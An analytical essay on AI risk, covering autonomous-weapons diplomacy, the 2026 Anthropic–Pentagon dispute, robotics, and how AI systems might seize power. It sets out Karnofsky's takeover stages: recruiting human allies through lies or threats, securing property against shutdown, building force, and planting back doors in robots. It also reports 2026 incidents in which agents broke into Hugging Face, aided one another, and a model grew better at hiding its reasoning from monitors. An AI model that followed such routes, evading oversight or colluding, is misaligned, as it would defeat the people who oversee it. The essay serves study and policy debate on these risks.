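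The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on how people supervise them. A ship could keep its automatic missile defences under this plan.

Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico led a push for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty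 mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that the 98 include countries that were only open to negotiating such an agreement. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters' text became weaker during the final night. At about 2 am on November 21, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 am, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

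The conference gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. This criticism is more convincing, because Russia or the United States can still block a binding agreement once the drafting is finished. A detailed draft could nevertheless help countries that want to negotiate elsewhere.

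Løvold thinks they will have to. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about this way, after negotiations under the same convention failed to produce a ban. Most countries gave up these mines under the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five countries near Russia decided to leave. An autonomous weapons treaty without the biggest military powers would do little to prevent a flash war between them, but it might do more to keep anti-personnel drones off the open market, where terrorists could buy them.

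Even a strong agreement in Geneva would not bar governments from using autonomous weapons against protesters, because the convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and other internal unrest.

### US policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The US directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban them, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that it bans some. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each target. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before troops use them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks don't need this approval, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

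These rules became part of a public fight in early 2026. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified military networks. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and said fully autonomous ones might also prove necessary. But he said current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude in either way, and that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how the military uses its tools.

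Anthropic refused to give way by the Pentagon's February 27 deadline. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage the military. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Meanwhile, the *Washington Post* reported that US forces were still using Claude to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran, as part of a system called Maven. Anthropic's exceptions didn't rule this out, because people made the final decisions.

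OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The contract bars the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon's directive allows weapons that choose their own targets once officials have approved them.

The Pentagon has a good argument about democracy, since voters can't remove Amodei, and an army can't plan around a supplier that might change its mind during a war. But Anthropic was refusing to sell a product for a purpose it considered unsafe, as companies often do, and the government could have bought from someone else. Punishing the company as a security threat also gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about what their models do badly.

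The immediate effect on weapons was probably small. A drone needs a compact vision system that works in a fraction of a second, and a large language model is poorly suited to that. The two sides were also using the term "autonomous weapons", whose meaning nobody can agree on, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum that favoured the Pentagon's side. Under it, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, so the 2023 rules may already be out of date. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations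 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command was still taking shape by December, and an internal memo set deadlines for the work (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The memorandum also prevents a company from withdrawing a model that the military is already using, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. An army needs to know that its software will keep working, but developers often discover a model's most harmful behavior months after releasing it, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach in old records. If a developer found a similar problem in a model that helped choose targets, it could warn the Pentagon, but only the Pentagon could decide to stop using the model.

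## Robots and control of the physical world

A common objection to stories of AI takeover is that software has no body, so people could simply switch it off. An AI system can't refuel a generator or replace a broken cooling fan, and it can't stop an engineer who walks into the data centre and cuts the power. The objection has four steps:

1. To hold power for long, an AI system needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, which come from factories.
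2. People supply all of these.
3. People could stop supplying them, and would do so if the system turned against them.
4. People therefore have a veto over any AI system that seeks lasting power.

The argument doesn't cover every catastrophe. A terrorist who uses AI to attack a city doesn't need the AI to survive afterwards.

A reader commenting on the 80,000 Hours article on power-seeking predicts that an AI would lose a war against humanity today, because "it needs electricity to live and we don't". The reader adds that almost all military equipment has some manual parts, though this may change. The point about electricity is only half right, because humanity did without it for most of history but modern cities need it for water and food. People could therefore cut the power to a few data centres far more easily than to a whole country.

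The veto's speed also depends on what people withhold. Without mains electricity, a data centre relies on backup generators, which usually have fuel for a few days at most. Withholding new chips would take much longer to work. During 54 days of training Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, faulty chips or their memory caused roughly 220 interruptions, according to Meta's 2024 report. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate, and half in about seven years. Cooling equipment might fail sooner, but an AI system with its own power supply could probably last a long time without new chips.

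### Getting people to do the work

In his Cold Takes article, Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for AI systems, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they, like the AI systems, would have no bodies on Earth.

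AI systems could get people to act for them in the physical world by paying or deceiving them. Karnofsky suggests that human accomplices could rent servers and also own an "AI headquarters" where AI systems built robots. Electricians and builders working there wouldn't need to know who was really employing them.

An electrician hired by an AI system can still walk out or call the police after learning what the work is for. The system might replace one electrician, but it couldn't easily hide a whole supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. Wages are also useful only while people can spend them, so an AI system that had wrecked the human economy would struggle to hire anyone. Hired workers could help an AI system through a period of weakness, but it would still depend on people.

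People who refused to work for wages might still work under threat. Ukrainian staff went on operating the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after Russian troops seized it in March 2022, partly because leaving it unattended would have endangered everyone nearby. Workers at a power station that supplied both a hospital and a data centre running a hostile AI would face a similar choice. This weakens the claim that people would use their veto, since stopping work could hurt the people they most wanted to protect.

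### Taking over existing machines

An AI system could also try to operate machines that people have already built. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026).

Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a movement an engineer programmed. A welding robot can't leave its station to repair a transformer, and anyone in the building can cut its power. Armed drones can travel, but they need people to recharge and rearm them. Humanoid robots could use tools and buildings designed for people, but the Unitree G1, one of the most popular models, runs for only about two hours on a charge.

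Karnofsky also suggests that AI systems could work with people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors, and take control of the robots later. The people might not know what they were helping to build. This would overcome the shortage of suitable machines, but it would take years, and somebody might find the back doors.

### An economy that people automate themselves

The most convincing reply is that people could give up their veto without ever deciding to, even if the AI system never steals or hides anything. Companies buy robots because they are cheaper than workers, and each purchase makes sense on its own. If this goes on long enough, robots will be running the power stations and repairing one another.

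Karnofsky thinks this would happen by default. In his scenario, AI systems with hostile aims mostly behave well while their role in the economy grows, much as a population planning a revolution avoids small uprisings that are certain to fail.

This could happen only as fast as robots improve and factories build them. In the meantime, people might discover that the systems were misaligned, or decide to keep crews who could run essential services by hand, as Ukraine's power companies did after the 2015 attack. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours article also points out that a slow takeover leaves time for rival AI systems with different goals to appear, and expects them to fight one another. Karnofsky's scenario assumes they would cooperate against people instead, and neither he nor the commenter has much evidence on this point.

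### What robots can do now

Robots have improved quickly in 2026, but their abilities are uneven. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced its first model that could control an entire humanoid robot, where earlier models had controlled only the upper body. According to the company's results, given in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time, and a robot that maintained a data centre would need both skills.

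In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version on November 10. This vision-language-action model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. In laboratory tests, it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, while the earlier model used for comparison never succeeded, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). It moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%.

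Google also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time. A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line moved, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

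A success rate of 96% is impressive for a humanoid but may be too low for a factory. If that rate is per bracket, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and someone would have to find and correct them.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, mostly by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well models could control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

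Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, and Astra always succeeded at fitting a part onto a cart arriving on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes got into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Clothes change shape when a robot grips them, so they are much harder to handle than a rigid part.

Models may also recognise an object without knowing how to hold it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated test, in which a model identified a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it once testers told it to use the handles. All four leading language models in that test did worse than a specialised robot model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. They also did worse when the camera images were poor, as they often would be in a dusty factory.

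On real robots, the best language model fully completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks in the RoboDojo-RC test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Few businesses would pay that much for work a person can do in a few minutes.

These figures could soon be out of date. Playground combines many robot tests into an index and measures progress by the odds that the best model outscores a leading model from 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace, it would complete about a quarter. The faster pace is based on only three months of data, and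 Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in robot progress.

### How many robots there are

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and China accounted for 59% of them. IFR expects installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. That is too slow to suggest that factories are about to replace their workers. IFR (2026) puts the world average at 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory employees. Even South Korea, which has the highest figure at 1,066, has more than nine factory employees for every robot.

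Humanoid robot numbers are much smaller but growing much faster. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in all of 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The research firm IDC estimates that they shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Other counts for the same six months also show rapid growth, but they range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

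Only 13% of these humanoids went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, while more than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and collecting training data (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). That makes about 3,000 new humanoids in factories in six months, or roughly one for every 100 ordinary industrial robots installed.

### From one production line to a whole economy

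A robot's success on one production line is weak evidence that robots could run an economy, partly because engineers choose tasks that suit the robot. Sorting brackets, for example, is repetitive, and the brackets are rigid and arrive in a known place. The same factory also needs people who can trace a strange noise or repair a leaking pipe behind a wall. Simulations leave out other difficulties, such as worn parts, dirty sensors and the need to clean up after a dropped object.

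Small failure rates also add up over long tasks. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and try something else. A robot that could do the same might finish long tasks with a much lower success rate at each step, so its ability to recover from errors may matter more than that rate.

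Some factories already run for a while without people. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. But people still bring in the parts and maintain the power supply. To stop depending on people, an AI system would need robots that could also mine the metal, make the motors and repair the factory machines.

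Automation would therefore have to be almost complete before people lost their veto. If robots did 95% of the work of keeping the electricity on, the people who did the other 5% could still shut it off. But a ruler or an AI system would need to bribe or threaten fewer people, so the veto could weaken well before it disappeared.

### How long full automation might take

The best-known estimate comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. These estimates cover both office and physical jobs, and are for when such machines would be possible, not when companies would have built enough of them.

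The survey is a poor guide to the date because a small change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. The year for a 50% chance was 2047 when respondents were asked about every "task" instead of every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The survey also predates nearly all the robot results of 2026.

Production figures give another rough check. IDC expects annual humanoid shipments to pass 750,000 in 2030, about one robot for every 5,000 people in the world's workforce. If output then doubled every year, manufacturers would have shipped a billion humanoids by the end of 2040. Few industries have ever kept up that pace for a decade, but AI systems that designed factories and directed human builders might speed up production. An economy that could run without people therefore looks very unlikely by 2030 but harder to rule out in the 2040s.

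### Robots in official assessments

The European Commission's safety chapter treats control of physical systems as a possible source of risk, but not as one of the four risks that every company must assess. It sets no level of robotic ability at which a company must act.

The chapter applies to a model's developer, not to a company that builds the model into a robot. The developer is supposed to take account of foreseeable uses, including other software that might incorporate the model. That could be difficult if hundreds of robot makers were using it. Developers must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of each risk for which they have defined levels, so a developer that hasn't defined levels for robotics doesn't have to make a forecast about it.

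OpenAI's Tracked Categories and the areas in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* don't include robotics. Parts of both companies' frameworks could still apply to a robot, for example if a model hacked into a factory.

Google tests whether people can trick its models into using robots dangerously. Along with Gemini Robotics 2.5, it published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% figure doesn't apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5. The test is useful against misuse, but it doesn't measure whether AI systems could manage without people.

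A threshold for a single model may be the wrong tool for that question, because the danger depends on how many robots there are and what work people have handed over to them, and no developer controls either. Governments could instead measure how long power stations, water companies and chip factories would keep running without human workers. They could also measure how long those services would last without AI, since people can't switch AI off if doing so would cut off their own water. An operator could test this by switching the AI off for a day while staff run the service by hand, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

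## How the capabilities could combine

Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once and called for research into which combinations would be worst. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly argues that AI risk comes from interactions between areas such as hacking, biology and nuclear weapons.

Each ability has limits that another could remove. An AI system that can only hack might steal millions from a bank but have no way to pay for repairs to its own servers. If it could also persuade people, it could hire someone to do the repairs.

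### Replaceable and essential abilities

To profit from robbing a bank, a thief needs both a way in and somewhere to keep the money. A software flaw, a stolen password or a bribed employee would each be enough to get in, but a thief with all three would still need somewhere to keep the money.

This difference greatly affects estimates of risk. Suppose an AI system seeking lasting power needs money, computers that nobody can switch off, and physical force, and has a 30% chance of getting each. If the chances are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of getting all three.

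Suppose an AI must meet three needs and has three routes to each. To get money, for example, it could steal it, earn it or ask supporters for donations. If each route independently has a 30% chance of working, the AI has about a 66% chance of meeting any one need and about a 28% chance of meeting all three. With only one route to each need, the chance of meeting all three would be about 2.7%, so the extra routes make success about ten times more likely even though no single route is more likely to work.

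In practice, a model's abilities are correlated. A model that is too weak to steal money may also be too weak to earn much, so its backup routes help less than they do in the calculation. But a model that can meet one need is more likely to be able to meet the others, since general improvements like those behind Mythos Preview's hacking help with many tasks.

Defenders can stop a plan by blocking any one thing it requires, but blocking one way of getting money achieves little if others remain open. They should therefore look for the requirement that can be met in the fewest ways. At the moment that is probably physical upkeep, which still depends on people.

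Better robots would open another route. According to a RAND paper on robotics, millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though their benefits will probably outweigh the risks in most settings.

### Karnofsky's scenario

In his Cold Takes article, Karnofsky describes how these abilities could add up to the defeat of humanity, by which he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to assume that AI systems with roughly human skills are working together to overthrow humanity, for whatever reason, and considers only whether they would succeed. His argument has four stages:

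1. **Many copies.** Companies run hundreds of millions of AI systems because doing so is profitable.
2. **Human allies.** The systems win people over with lies, threats or sincere promises to treat them well after the takeover. Their allies could include political leaders and chief executives.
3. **Property safe from shutdown.** The allies buy land and servers in their own names, or a government agrees to protect the systems.
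4. **Overwhelming force.** The systems build weapons, or get into so many computers that they can disable most other people's equipment.

The third stage is the most important, because until then people can still switch the systems off. Karnofsky doesn't think the property would have to stay secret. It could hold enough weapons to make governments reluctant to attack, as many small countries do. Outsiders might know that the AI systems there were gathering resources but not realise how dangerous the systems had become. The systems could also spread across several sites, so that one raid wouldn't stop them.

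AI systems could complete most of these stages in several ways, and one resource can help with more than one stage. For instance, if armies had already put AI systems in charge of drones, the systems could use the drones to defend their own property and later to attack.

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that the number of AI copies alone is enough reason to worry about AI. This is a useful reply to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, but it depends more on the assumption that the copies would cooperate, because a hundred million copies working for different purposes would be much less dangerous than a hundred million working together.

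### When one ability is enough

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith generally considers specialised systems safer. A system that excels at medical research but can't hack, invest or manipulate people could be just as useful for curing cancer as one that can, and much less dangerous.

But he warns that a system with one strong ability could still do great harm. A system very good at hacking and copying itself could spread widely, one that controlled automated weapons could use them, and one good at manipulation could decide an election.

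On one view, the worst scenarios need several abilities because causing a disaster is easier than keeping power afterwards. The NotPetya cyberattack did enormous damage but didn't remove anyone from power. To rule over people permanently, an AI system would also have to survive their attempts to stop it.

Carlsmith also points out that a group of specialised systems can act like one general system if they coordinate well. Keeping hacking, persuasion and robotics in separate models therefore gives a company less protection if those models can pass tasks to one another.

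### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report sets out an argument for catastrophe by 2070 and gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. The systems must also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
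|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
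| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fourth premise already describes an enormous disaster, costing about 100 times as much as NotPetya or six times as much as Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith published the estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future. This claim is broader because it isn't limited to the period up to 2070 or to these six premises.

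The fifth premise is where the capabilities have to work together, because the systems must overcome everything people do to stop them. The other five premises multiply to 12.8%, so the final answer is 12.8% of whatever number goes there:

| Chance that power-seeking grows to full disempowerment | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
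| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other estimates but thinks humanity would almost always regain control can therefore put the risk of catastrophe well below 1%. Being certain that humanity would lose raises it to only about 13%, so anyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not must disagree with Carlsmith about the earlier premises.

Two of those premises look stronger now than they did in 2021. Companies are already selling agents that plan over many steps and do some hacking tasks as well as experts. Setting the first two premises to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the result to 9.9%. The probability of the third premise might also need to be higher, since developers have had less time to learn how to make such systems safe than if the systems had arrived in the 2050s.

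Carlsmith warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to call any one step nearly certain. To check this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

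The product also leaves out other routes to the same result, such as a system that seeks power without meeting his definition of an advanced planner. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count people who use obedient AI to take over a country, so his figure doesn't cover every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill every human being if it tried, not just cause civilisation to collapse. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

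They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and spread out.
- **Pandemics.** The team considered extinction plausible but very hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
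- **Climate change.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, but enormous quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The report called this a true extinction threat but said it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about, according to the technology news site The Sociable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had all four of these: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

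Some of the requirements on that list have substitutes, so it is less restrictive than it looks. A person who wanted to destroy humanity could give the system its goal, and payments or threats could partly replace persuasion. The ability to keep operating without people is much harder to replace, and no AI system is close to having it.

An AI system doesn't have to kill everyone to take control, however. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, or one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI system that forced a similar surrender could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with the survivors.

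The comparison is a fair criticism of counting deaths, but it makes conquest look too easy. Germany already had an army in the country and could threaten to bomb other cities. An AI system would need an equally convincing threat, so it would still have to acquire weapons and protect them.

RAND's study is therefore good evidence that extinction would be hard to cause, but it provides little evidence about the chance of losing control. Karnofsky also distinguishes the two. He told Wiblin and Harris that a successful AI takeover might not kill everyone, because the AI systems could leave people with a decent life on Earth while giving up very little.

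Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make it harder for either an AI system or a person to cause extinction.

### Could an untested plan work?

An AI system can't practise taking over the world. Its plan would have to work against billions of people who could respond in ways it hadn't foreseen. If the plan had 20 essential steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the whole plan would have only a 36% chance.

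Carlsmith agrees that seeking power is very different from getting it. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including AI of its own. He also warns against assuming that a system better than people at something can do anything physically possible.

But a failed step doesn't end a plan if the system can try again. Most of the actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, but the agents still got in. An AI system could also practise many of the steps separately while doing ordinary work, such as running a business or testing a client's security.

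There could also be many attempts. If each had a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one takeover if they were independent, but people would improve their defences after every failure they noticed. The objection is therefore strongest against an open attack, which would alert everyone at once, and weaker against a slow accumulation of money and influence, where a system could hide its mistakes or pass them off as accidents.

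### Would rival AI systems interfere?

Several companies and governments have advanced AI, so a system that tried to take over might face others just as capable. Banks, armies and power companies would use AI to defend themselves. A hostile system might also threaten other AI systems' goals as well as people.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems wouldn't protect people if the systems cooperated against them. Carlsmith adds that people could lose control even if the systems competed with one another, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world although no single person or country rules it.

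The Hugging Face attack offers a little evidence for both sides. Some of OpenAI's agents risked their own results to help the others, but the agents all came from one company and had similar tasks, so this doesn't show that models from rival companies would unite. On the other side, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring helped catch the intruders.

Rivalry protects people only if enough of the capable systems are on their side. Karnofsky described a good outcome to Wiblin and Harris in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. Carlsmith worries that careful companies may have to accept slower or weaker models to make them safe, in which case the systems defending people could fall behind the ones they are meant to stop.

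### Warning shots and correction

The most hopeful objection is that AI systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones, and people will fix the problem. Carlsmith quotes a 2020 version of this argument from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Garfinkel expected that if progress was gradual, people would notice a serious problem well before it became catastrophic, and he hoped they wouldn't keep building systems that failed in the same horrible way.

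Carlsmith also expects such early failures, which he calls warning shots. He thinks the response to them could well prevent a catastrophe. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws, and a frightening enough incident could lead to international bans that would otherwise be unthinkable. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and ethical objections have prevented human cloning.

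He gives three reasons not to rely on this. People can notice a problem without knowing how to solve it. A developer that punishes a model for lying may teach it to lie only when it won't be caught. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which bad behaviour people will catch. A drop in incidents could then look like progress even if the underlying problem remained.

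Carlsmith's third reason is that some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or fear losing to a competitor. He compares this with climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

Karnofsky worries more about timing. He points out that revolutions also have warning signs, but people can go from obeying a government to fighting it very quickly once they think they can win. He told Wiblin and Harris that he usually prefers to deal with problems as they appear, but he makes an exception for AI because systems might go from nearly human ability to something far more powerful within months or a few years.

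### The response to the events of 2026

Garfinkel was right that warnings would come early. The break-ins of 2026 all happened before any AI system was close to being able to take over, and they did little damage.

In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts for similar cases. The companies spent time and money on this, and they acted much faster than the world responded to climate change.

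Other parts of the record fit Carlsmith's account better. OpenAI didn't act on the early signs of the Hugging Face attack in time to prevent it. Less than two months later, the company released Astra, which was better at hacking than any model it had sold before. OpenAI added new safeguards before the release, but had to pause training again later in September.

It is also unclear how far the companies have fixed the underlying problem. OpenAI's models attack surrounding computers far less often when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, but that doesn't show they would behave well without that software and those instructions. Anthropic's newer models do better than Mythos 5 in a simulation of one incident, but still sometimes cause severe harm. Astra has become better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, so future warning signs may be harder to see.

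On balance, the events of 2026 support Carlsmith's view more than Garfinkel's. People noticed the failures and made real changes, but they kept building more capable systems before they could show that the changes were enough. A few months is still too short to conclude that correction will fail, and Carlsmith never claimed it would.

A harder test would come if a company could make its models safe only by giving up its place among the leaders. In an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's 2025 post, Karnofsky said he didn't know what would happen if a leading company announced that it was stopping because its AI was unsafe. Governments and competitors might take the danger seriously, or they might laugh and carry on. OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of how its competitors would react to a company that stopped for good. Carlsmith doesn't want to leave the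 decision to stop to individual companies, and supports rules that would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely.
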